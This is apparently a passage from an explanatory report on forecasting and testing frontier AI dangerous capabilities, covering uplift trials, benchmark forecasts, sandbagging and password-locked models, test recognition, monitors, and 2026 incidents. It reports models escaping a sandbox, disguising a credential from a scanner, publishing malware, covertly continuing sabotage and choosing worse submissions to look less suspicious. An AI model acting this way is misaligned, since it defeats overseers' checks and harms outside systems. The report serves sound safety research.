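Experts wrote the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test and included the details needed to answer them. A novice in a laboratory first has to notice that something has gone wrong, then work out which details matter and describe them to the model. In the trial, 40% of the participants who had access to models never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most, probably because a video can show how to handle equipment and what healthy cells look like.

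A model can also outscore experts and still be wrong too often for a beginner to rely on. The leading model of 2025 scored 43.8%, which means it failed more than half of the test questions. A novice could spend a week following bad advice that a virologist might recognize.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad advice had mattered more than the original results suggested. They reanalysed one task in which participants had to choose the right materials and method on a computer before doing the practical work. In the original analysis, 56 people in the model group were counted as having requested the right materials, but only 12 completed the task, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. Many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, however, and their notebooks showed that some then used them. Only 29 people had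 a combination of materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded, which raises the success rate from 21% to 41%.

Those 29 may have been more capable than the others to begin with, so better advice might not have brought everyone else up to 41%. Even so, the reanalysis changes what people should expect from later models. More accurate models would help little if practical skill were the only obstacle, but uplift could grow as the advice improves if wrong advice was part of the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written prompts better.

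Chan and colleagues suggest that the effect could also be larger for someone with basic university biology than for a complete novice, because someone with that background can ask more precise questions and recognise some of the errors. The trial can't test this, since it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It also supplied the equipment and materials, which someone working in secret would have to obtain.

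### Trials that take longer than a model generation

These results suggest that an ability can appear at different times in written tests, in trials with people and in real-world effects. By early 2025, models were outscoring virologists on written tests. That summer, novices with similar models did not complete significantly more of the core laboratory work than novices without them. Neither result shows whether anyone has become better able to cause an outbreak. Trials have already found that models can persuade people, but the effect on an election or a fraud would depend on how many people are willing to talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes.

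Laboratory trials are also slow compared with model development. OpenAI released GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended, and Hong and colleagues published their results six months after it ended. The reanalysis followed in November 2026 and compared the advice models give, which is again closer to a written test than to laboratory work. No completed laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to be public, so the best evidence on what novices can do in a laboratory comes from models more than a year old.

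Developers run their own smaller trials before releasing models. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic found notable uplift on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons when it tested Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, and that this contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Such trials are more current than academic ones, but some earlier uplift studies had only eight to ten participants. Vaccaro and colleagues also criticise trials by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for missing control groups and for using methods too different to compare.

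Vaccaro and colleagues propose estimating the uplift of a new model from its scores on written tests, using a formula fitted to the results of earlier trials. Researchers would run a new trial only as an occasional check, or when the estimate passed a set limit. This would be much faster, but there are too few good trials to fit the formula reliably. Someone relying on virology scores alone in 2025 would probably have expected a much clearer benefit in the laboratory than Hong and colleagues found.

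## Forecasts made in advance and how they turned out

The formula that Vaccaro and colleagues want for uplift would, like any other forecasting method, have to predict a result that nobody has seen yet. Fitting a curve to existing results is much easier. A researcher can usually make a formula with four adjustable numbers pass through any four points, but it may still be badly wrong about the fifth. CSET raises this problem with the smooth measures that made many sudden jumps disappear, since researchers devised those measures only after others had found the jumps.

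Many studies use a backtest, in which researchers hide some results from finished models, fit their formula to the rest and check it against the hidden ones. This is better than fitting alone, but researchers can still try several methods and publish whichever did best. That is much harder with a forecast they recorded before anyone trained or tested the model.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

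OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two predictions that the company made while it was training the model. One was for the loss on its own computer code, which it had kept out of the training data. OpenAI's researchers fitted a scaling law to small models:

L = aC^b + c

C is the computation used in training, c is the loss that no amount of computation would remove, and a and b are fitted numbers. The small models had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The researchers made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run started, without using partial results from the run, and the prediction was very accurate.

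The other prediction concerned HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that succeed. The researchers found that the average of −ln(pass rate) over a group of problems falls roughly as a power of computation, C. Suppose a small model's average is 3, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 5%, and the average falls as C^−0.2. With a thousand times as much computation, the average would be 0.75 and the typical pass rate 47%, so a steady formula can predict a large rise in successes.

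OpenAI recorded these predictions before training finished, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It reports that the predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as accurate for most of the others, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI published the predictions together with the results, so outsiders must rely on OpenAI's account of when it made them.

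The method works only if small models sometimes solve the problem, because nobody can extrapolate from a pass rate of zero. It predicted how strong an existing ability would become, which is easier than predicting whether a missing one will appear. OpenAI also acknowledges that some abilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

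*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) extends this approach to rarer successes. Its method, PassUntil, has a model keep producing answers until one passes, so that researchers can measure very low pass rates. For the hardest problems, the researchers also used the model's loss on the correct answer to estimate the pass rate. Their predictions for HumanEval were less accurate for one series of models than for another, but improved when they treated each problem separately. If a model succeeds once in 50,000 attempts, a tester needs about 50,000 answers to see one success, which is feasible when a program marks the answers but not when a biologist has to.

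### Contests and surveys

OpenAI knew how it was training GPT-4 and how much computation the model would use. Outside forecasters usually have to guess what developers will build, when they will finish and which results they will publish.

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. On MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, the best score at the time was 6.9%. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022 and that the actual best score was 50.3%.

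The winning result, from a model called Minerva, appeared on the last eligible day, so the forecast would have looked much better with a deadline one day earlier. Hypermind also limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express. But these factors do not fully explain the error. Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, to predict the 2026 MATH score without that limit, and the group gave only about a one-in-four chance that it would exceed 50.3%.

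The forecasters underestimated progress on some tasks but not all. They predicted a score of 57.1% on MMLU, the 57-subject exam, and the result was about 68%. Progress in recognising actions in videos was also somewhat faster than they expected, but progress in recognising deliberately altered images was somewhat slower.

Forecasts for the following year were better. In July 2022, Steinhardt recorded his predictions for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports a MATH result of 69.6%, slightly below the middle of his predicted range, and an MMLU result slightly above the middle of his range for that benchmark. Forecasts on the public site Metaculus were about as good. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but were far too low on MMLU. Their median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, and GPT-4 later scored 86.4%. In a separate tournament, forecasters with strong general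 records initially gave a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% by 2024. They hadn't taken Minerva into account, although it had already scored 50%.

A participant commented under Steinhardt's post that he had skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's result for many months before the public did. Forecasting errors in these contests therefore partly reflect what developers keep secret, and an outsider's surprise is only weak evidence that the developer was surprised.

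Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* evaluates a more recent survey, in which 421 people predicted the best scores for the end of 2025. Most of them had some professional or academic experience in AI.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering, where 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
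| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real programs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

These forecasts were much closer than those of 2021, but some participants had a better starting point than the table suggests. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to 71.7%, and the organisers updated the reference figures several weeks after the survey opened.

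The forecasters' largest error was on Cybench, the only one of the five benchmarks that directly tests a hazardous ability. Epoch AI suspects from their written reasons that many overestimated how reluctant companies would be to publish high hacking scores. Others expected the benchmark to be hard and didn't extrapolate from earlier results.

The same survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels for its models. The median forecasts gave a 60% chance of an increase for cyber-offence and a 30% chance for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised both levels. Many participants had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. Epoch AI concludes that they were wrong, but a risk level is a company's classification of its own models. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which used models from mid-2025, found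 no significant benefit on its core tasks. The survey's question about persuasion could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework.

A similar survey has already produced another underestimate. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked a panel of experts to predict the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

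The benchmark's problems change over time, and FRI warns that later scores may be lower, although the final answer to its question can't now fall below 33%. A reader commented under the article that the set contained only 15 hard problems, which would mean GPT-5.2 solved five. If that is right, luck could explain part of the error. A model that solves 14% of such problems in the long run would solve at least five of 15 about one time in twenty, and the chance that at least one model does so is higher when several attempt the set. However, earlier FRI research found that both experts and experienced forecasters had underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and a third benchmark.

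### Two models that outran the trend in hacking

AISI tracks a model's hacking ability by its time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Task length is AISI's estimate of how long a human expert would take. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* published that figure. By February 2026, AISI's estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. In May, AISI could not yet tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

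Growth in task length from 16 minutes to eight hours takes about five doublings, which is a little over three years if each takes eight months and just under two years if each takes 4.7 months. About half a year after Sonnet 4.5 came out, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks longer than eight hours. That comparison probably exaggerates the speed of progress, because there were only six tasks and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best hacking model of its time.

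AISI describes its curve as an imperfect model and not a prediction, so this was not a failed forecast in the way that the 12.7% for MATH was. But anyone who had used the curve to plan would have been unprepared. AISI had found that the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, so it did not depend heavily on a single past model. That check could not establish whether the next model would follow the trend.

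A forecast also depends on the starting date chosen for the trend. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by the firm Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals to help measure task lengths. The study found that these capabilities had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. A forecaster with the same data would still have had to decide which trend would continue.

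Epoch AI measured the deviation in another way, by fitting a straight line to the best scores since early 2025 on its combined index of security benchmarks. Mythos Preview reached its score about seven months earlier than the line predicted (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 about three months earlier (1 to 5 months). A company that had timed its defences by the trend would have been late for both models, though possibly by only a month for GPT-5.5.

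Epoch AI calculated these leads after both models had come out, and much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from a few benchmarks, including ExploitGym and ExploitBench, that appeared only after its announcement. The figures are good evidence that the model broke with the past trend, but they can't show what a careful forecaster would have predicted with the tests available in March.

Forecasts of general software ability have also gone out of date quickly. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) describes its author's mid-January forecast of how long a software task models would be able to complete half the time in 2026. By early March, the forecast already seemed clearly too low.

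### Why broad measures are steadier

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines dozens of benchmarks in many subjects into one score for each model. By early 2026, the best score had been rising by about 15 points a year, steadily enough for forecasters to extrapolate it with some confidence.

An average of many test scores can rise steadily even if each score jumps unpredictably. Suppose an index averages 40 tests, and on each test the score jumps from 0 to 100% at a date nobody can predict. If those dates are scattered over 40 months, the average rises by about 30 points a year. A forecaster could predict next year's average fairly well without knowing which 12 or so tests would jump. If one of the tests measures the ability to write exploits, the forecast for the average is almost no help in predicting when models will gain that ability. The ECI uses a statistical model instead of a plain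 average, but the same reasoning applies.

Averaging reduces error less when the errors have a common cause. If scores on single tests typically miss their trends by 10 points, and the misses are independent, the average of 37 tests typically misses by 10/√37, or about 1.6 points. But a new training method or a much larger model may raise many scores at once. If the misses on any two tests have a correlation of 0.3, the average typically misses by about 5.6 points, and adding more tests hardly reduces this error.

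Much of Mythos Preview's advance in hacking may have come with a general advance. Anthropic calculates its own version of the general capability index, partly from internal benchmarks. A line through its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rose by 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above that line, within the usual error, but Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. That is close to its seven-month lead in Epoch AI's security index, especially since the seven-month figure is uncertain. The comparison is rough because the two indices use different benchmarks.

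Models from one developer can also be consistently stronger in one subject than in another. Epoch AI's *AI in math* finds that Claude models have tended to do better on software engineering than expected from their general ECI scores, and worse on mathematics. A forecaster could correct for such a difference if it stayed constant, but the mathematics gap may be shrinking, since the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were both within a point of their general scores.

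### Newer methods

OpenAI's method for GPT-4 needed small models that sometimes succeeded. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) look for signs of an ability in models that still score no better than chance. They train small models further on examples of the task, which can bring out an ability that would otherwise appear only in larger models. They vary the number of examples to estimate how this extra training changes the model size at which the ability appears, then extrapolate to predict the size at which it would appear without the training. They backtested the method on ordinary benchmarks where larger models had already succeeded. To use it for a hazardous ability, a developer would need hazardous training examples. The developer might also struggle to tell whether the examples had revealed an approaching ability or taught it.

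Lourie, Hu and Cho found that only 39% of tasks in one collection followed a simple curve, and they have since worked on a method that doesn't assume one. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) train a small neural network called NeuNeu on the records of 144 finished training runs to learn how test scores tend to develop. NeuNeu then predicts a new run's test scores for the last 80% of training, using the scores from the first 20% and the probabilities that the model being trained gives to individual tokens of ordinary text.

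On 66 tests, NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 percentage points. A standard S-shaped formula had an average error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers had given it the true future loss. NeuNeu also worked on families of models it had not been trained on, including one with a different design. Its prediction ranges, which were meant to contain 80% of the true scores, contained 77.6%.

This too was a backtest, on models with at most 12 billion parameters. NeuNeu can't help a developer decide whether to start a run, because it needs data from the beginning of that run. Its average error can also be low even if it makes a large error on one test, and that error could matter more for safety than all the good predictions. For example, if NeuNeu were wrong by 40 points on one test and by 1.4 points on each of the other 65, its average error would still be about 2 points.

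In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tries to predict when, within a single training run, a network will become able to do the repetition task that Baherwani and colleagues studied. A network solves this task with one attention head that looks at the previous token and another, called an induction head, that copies the right item. Howe trained 30 small networks on an artificial language, changing only the random seed, and treated the appearance of the previous-token head as a sign that the ability would follow.

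The alarm came about 975 steps before the ability appeared, a lead of roughly 15% of training. Networks that triggered it earlier also learned the task earlier, with a correlation of 0.977. Training loss ranked the networks equally well but gave only about 50 steps' notice. Howe then tested the rule, unchanged, on new networks. The ability appeared within the predicted 300-step window in all ten runs of a wider network and in nine of ten runs on a new artificial language.

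Howe also reports the rule's failures. In a language where looking at the previous token was useful for other reasons, the alarm went off in all ten networks that Howe had prevented from learning the task. These false alarms disappeared when the rule also required an early sign of the ability in the network's behaviour. Halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the appearance of the ability.

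Howe therefore replaced the fixed gap with a ratio, predicting that the ability would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step at which the alarm goes off. This rule was right in all five runs, but it is much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, it gives a window from about step 6,100 to step 7,500. Among the original 30 networks, the ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so the alarm would narrow the possibilities only slightly. The true ratios in the five runs were between 1.16 and 1.23, so a narrower window might also have worked, but testing that would require new runs.

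The paper's title claims more than these experiments can support. The experiments cover one elementary ability in tiny networks. The predictions were recorded in Howe's own public repository, with no outside body to check them. The method also depends on knowing which internal component comes first. Howe acknowledges that nobody knows this for most abilities of concern, and that developers of frontier models have only one run to learn from.

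None of the papers on these methods reports a test on a hazardous ability. OpenAI and the developers of PassUntil predicted performance on ordinary programming tasks, Snell et al. and the developers of NeuNeu used standard benchmarks, and Howe studied repetition. The record for hazardous abilities consists mainly of trend lines for hacking and a few survey questions about Cybench and OpenAI's risk levels. There are too few comparable laboratory trials of help with biological weapons to fit a trend.

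Hacking would be the easiest hazardous ability to test forecasts on, because a program can score the attempts and ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress. A developer could measure how often its current models reach each stage, then record a prediction for the next model before testing it. But measuring very rare successes would be expensive. Opus 4.7 averaged $30 per attempt on ExploitBench, and at that rate 50,000 attempts at a single flaw would cost $1.5 million.

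## What a safety assessment can establish

Nobody can yet reliably forecast a model's hazardous abilities, so developers judge its safety mainly by testing it. There is no specification to check the results against, so an assessor has to infer what the model can do from a limited number of attempts.

A model's success on a test is fairly easy to interpret once the assessor has checked that the model didn't cheat or copy a published answer. A failure is harder to interpret because the model may lack the ability, or it may have refused, given up early, needed a tool it didn't have, or done badly on purpose. A careful assessor who sees only failures therefore reports the test's prompts, tools, training and budget without claiming that the model lacks the ability.

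### No harmful answers in 300 trials

Suppose an assessor gives a model 300 requests like those it will receive in service, and none of its answers is harmful. Let p be the probability of a harmful answer to one request. If the trials are independent, the probability of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability equal 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

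For 300 trials the bound is 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.

At a million similar uses a day, an upper bound of 1% allows for up to 10,000 harmful answers daily. The true number could also be zero, because the test results are consistent with both. To lower the bound to one harmful answer a day, the assessor would need about three million trials with no harmful answers.

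Real problems can be much rarer than 1%. Anthropic searched the reinforcement-learning records of Claude Mythos 5 and found that in about 0.025% of training episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and excused it on the grounds that the website or application was fake. A random sample of 300 episodes would have had a 93% chance of containing no examples.

The calculation also assumes that each trial adds new information. If the assessor ran 30 prompts ten times each, and the result depends almost entirely on the prompt, the test amounts to about 30 independent trials. The bound is then 9.5%, or 95,000 harmful answers a day.

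Even a correct bound applies only to the conditions of the test. Suppose a certain wording tricks the model into a harmful answer half the time, and one request in 10,000 contains it. The overall rate is 0.005%, and 300 ordinary trials will almost certainly miss the problem. If the wording spreads online until 5% of requests contain it, the unchanged model's rate rises to 2.5%, or 25,000 harmful answers a day, which is well above the bound.

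New tools and users can invalidate the bound too. A model with access to a computer can run harmful code that would do nothing in a chat window until somebody ran it. A test based on requests from professional programmers gives no bound for lonely teenagers who use the same model as a companion. Users can also keep trying, and someone who makes 300 independent attempts at a request that works 1% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

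### Elicitation after training

Assessors can make a failed test more informative by trying harder to draw the ability out. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed ways to improve a finished model, including better prompts, tools such as web browsers, and software that lets a model work in steps or choose among several answers. For each technique, they estimated how much extra training computation would have raised the benchmark score by the same amount. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

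The estimates came from published results on particular benchmarks, so they don't apply to every task. They indicate roughly how much a technique invented after an assessment could raise a model's scores without changing the model's parameters. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues that no small team, however skilled, can draw out every capability that internet users will after release. Developers would therefore have to set their safety limits assuming that other people will draw out more capabilities than they did.

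Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers running trials with people decide in advance which conditions to vary, including the model's tools, its fine-tuning, the computation it uses when it runs, and how much practice participants have had with it.

A model might also hide an ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to use certain skills only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a weaker model. They tried to recover the skills without the password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough, and it sometimes recovered skills locked with a different password. Reinforcement learning often worked when the researchers could score answers but had no demonstrations.

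This is encouraging, but fine-tuning was less reliable without good demonstrations, and nobody can demonstrate a skill that exceeds human ability. The researchers had also trained the models to hide their skills in a known way. A model that learned to underperform during ordinary training might respond differently to fine-tuning.

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes how the company looked for it in Claude Mythos Preview. In one test, the model had to complete a side task without a monitor noticing. It succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it wrote out long reasoning, compared with about zero for earlier models. Better prompts made little difference. A version trained to comply with harmful requests did slightly worse, so refusals probably don't explain the low score.

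However, Anthropic did not fine-tune the model on this task, although fine-tuning had worked well on the password-locked models. It expected simple forms of such training to produce unrealistically good results. It therefore couldn't rule out sandbagging, but considered it unlikely, partly because scores had risen plausibly from one model to the next. In one attempt at a different test, Mythos Preview had several submissions that were unfairly good and chose a lower-scoring one to look less suspicious. A single case is poor evidence of a general strategy, but it means assessors can't assume a model is always trying to get the best score.

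### Tests that a model recognises

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real use. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) highlights Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. It did this more often in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with a lot of autonomy, where assessors most need realistic results.

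To measure how recognising tests affected the model's behaviour, Anthropic suppressed internal activity that it associated with this recognition. Some bad behaviour increased modestly, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions, while deception and power-seeking changed little. The ordinary tests had therefore probably made the model look slightly safer than it was on some measures. Anthropic also relies on records of employees' real work with the model, which contain no tests to recognise, but ordinary work rarely produces the strange or extreme situations that a tester can create.

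OpenAI has tried to make its tests more like real use by replaying earlier conversations with a new model in place of the old one, according to AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026). The method reportedly made models less likely to recognise that they were being tested, and it exposed a problem called "calculator hacking" before release. But the conversations were with older models, so they may not include the requests people will make once a model has a new ability.

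### What the incidents of 2026 revealed

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that models had misbehaved in ways the companies' earlier tests had missed. OpenAI had limited employees' access to a new model built to work on its own for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which this model was supposed to post its results only on the workplace chat service Slack. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted on GitHub.

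Earlier models stopped trying when the sandbox blocked them. An observer could have concluded that the sandbox was secure, when its security depended partly on the models' lack of persistence.

In another case, the model disguised a login credential so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it. Many of the safety controls checked one action at a time, and each action could look acceptable by itself. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows whole sessions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor.

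In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during hacking tests. The models were told that they had no internet access, but the people who set up the tests had left the connection open by mistake. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Its written reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was real.

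Anthropic regularly ran hacking exercises before releasing a model, but it had never tried one that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and couldn't be solved within the permitted scope. Its tests also gave no clear warning when it chose between two versions of Mythos 5. Only one version had been trained on tasks that rewarded it for accepting that it couldn't succeed. The other did slightly worse on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found this second version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it, a decision it now considers a mistake. It had treated a small, uncertain difference as unimportant, which is the error that equivalence tests are meant to prevent.

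After the incidents, Anthropic built simulations of similar situations. In one, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. None of these models carried out the attack in a simplified version of the July incident, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The same model's rate of harmful behavior can therefore be 82% in one situation and zero in another, and neither figure is its rate in ordinary use.

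The 82% also reflects a testing problem. The simulation software was meant to provoke bad behaviour, and in every harmful run the model correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. A model that recognises a test can therefore look either more dangerous or safer than it is, and an assessor may not know which.

These incidents mostly concern propensity. The companies already knew that their models could attack computer systems, and Anthropic was measuring that ability when the incidents happened. They had not anticipated how far the models would go when a task had no permitted solution.

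### Comparing the responses

Developers and regulators use several methods to deal with these limits. The methods help with three kinds of unpredictability: when an ability appears, how strong it is, and whether anyone thought to look for it. None of them can predict whether an ability will ever appear, though a test can confirm that it has.

| Response | Question it helps with | What it can miss |
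|---|---|---|
| Testing at intervals during training | When an ability appears | Abilities nobody tests for, and gains from later tools |
| Thresholds that trigger safeguards | How strong an ability is | Harms for which nobody has set a threshold |
| Staged release | How strong an ability is in real use, and what the tests left out | Rare problems that only a large number of users would meet |
| Monitoring after release | When a problem appears, and what the tests left out | Harm that happens before anyone can react |
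| Outside evaluation | How strong an ability is, and what the developer's tests left out | Anything the evaluators lack the time or access to find |
| Safety case | None directly, because it organises the other evidence | Hazards missing from the argument |

How often a model should be tested for dangerous abilities depends on how quickly an ability can develop. In late 2023, according to the *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI planned to test at least every time effective compute doubled, a measure that also counts the benefit of better algorithms. Anthropic's first policy allowed a fourfold increase between tests. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* prefers the shorter interval because in-context learning had emerged fully over a fivefold increase, so another important change might need only a threefold one. Such a change could begin and end between two of Anthropic's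 tests, but not between two of OpenAI's. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that developers typically planned to test both before and after deployment.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines levels of dangerous capability that require stronger safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, after the Hugging Face attack and preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet the "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI acted before it had proof, which makes sense when tests that find no dangerous capability are weak evidence of safety. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, much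 of which dated from 2023.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and the company added one for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, now in its third version, combines thresholds with written analysis. Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports, and if it releases a significantly more capable model, it must explain how that model's capabilities and propensities affect the analysis. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that this policy did not require the company to withhold Mythos Preview from general release. Anthropic chose to withhold the model largely because of its hacking ability.

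Capability thresholds would also have been the wrong tool for assessing GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more willing to go ahead without permission. OpenAI's tests caught these propensities before release. Comparing a model with its predecessor is easier than proving it safe, because the older model provides a standard that no specification does.

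OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages of release: research in closed environments, use by employees, and use by the public. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Anthropic added a 24-hour alignment review before it gave employees wide access to an early version of Mythos Preview. But according to Verma and Tkeshelashvili, the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored internal use. They conclude that control should depend more on staged access, monitoring and repeated approval than on tests before release.

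The first stage can cause harm. Anthropic's models attacked outside systems during tests. OpenAI now thinks developers should train frontier models without live internet access.

A monitor can catch behaviour that nobody thought to test, but only if it recognises the behaviour. Anthropic found that one of its existing monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the package incident, because it accepted the model's written claim that the environment was simulated. Without that written reasoning, it flagged about half. Searches of past records can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first search used AI agents to cover about 141,000 transcripts and missed an incident from January. The company found that incident in August, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

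The speed of monitoring matters as much as its coverage. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem and expects staff to pause the activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This monitoring adds about 20% to the monitored models' computation.

Outside evaluators may think of tests that a developer didn't. AISI gave Mythos Preview research work in which sabotage was already under way. Verma and Tkeshelashvili report that the model continued the sabotage twice as often as its predecessors, usually covertly. They also report that it hadn't sabotaged tasks it started from scratch, so an assessor who used only those tasks would have missed this behavior.

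Outside evaluators also make mistakes, and one partner built all the misconfigured tests behind Anthropic's four incidents. Anthropic has since given METR access to transcripts and employees for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. This investigation should reveal more than a brief test of a finished model, but it began only after the harm had occurred.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to assess four risks: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyber-offence, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. They must also look for other risks, so the code at least partly addresses abilities that nobody has thought to test.

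OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to match the code and a California law. It applies to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally, out of concern that they might get around oversight. Covering internal use matters a great deal because several of the year's incidents happened before release.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes three arguments a developer can make: that the model lacks dangerous abilities, that safeguards would prevent harm anyway, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. An argument from lack of ability depends on the model failing tests, so it has all the problems of elicitation. An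 argument from the model's good behaviour is weaker if the model can recognise tests.

Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee of safety is probably infeasible and suggests aiming to bound the probability of catastrophe instead. The sampling arithmetic indicates how hard that is. Aviation engineers can support such a bound with records that trace requirements to code, but language models have no equivalent records.

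In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of capability brings "emergent complexity". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines include tracking how often models recognise tests and blocking progress if the rate passes a set limit. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as nascent.

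A safety case is useful even without a precise probability, because it records the conditions each claim depends on. If a developer writes that 300 trials without a failure support a claim about a model without web access, anyone can see that the claim needs new evidence when the model gets a browser.

### Objections to the frameworks

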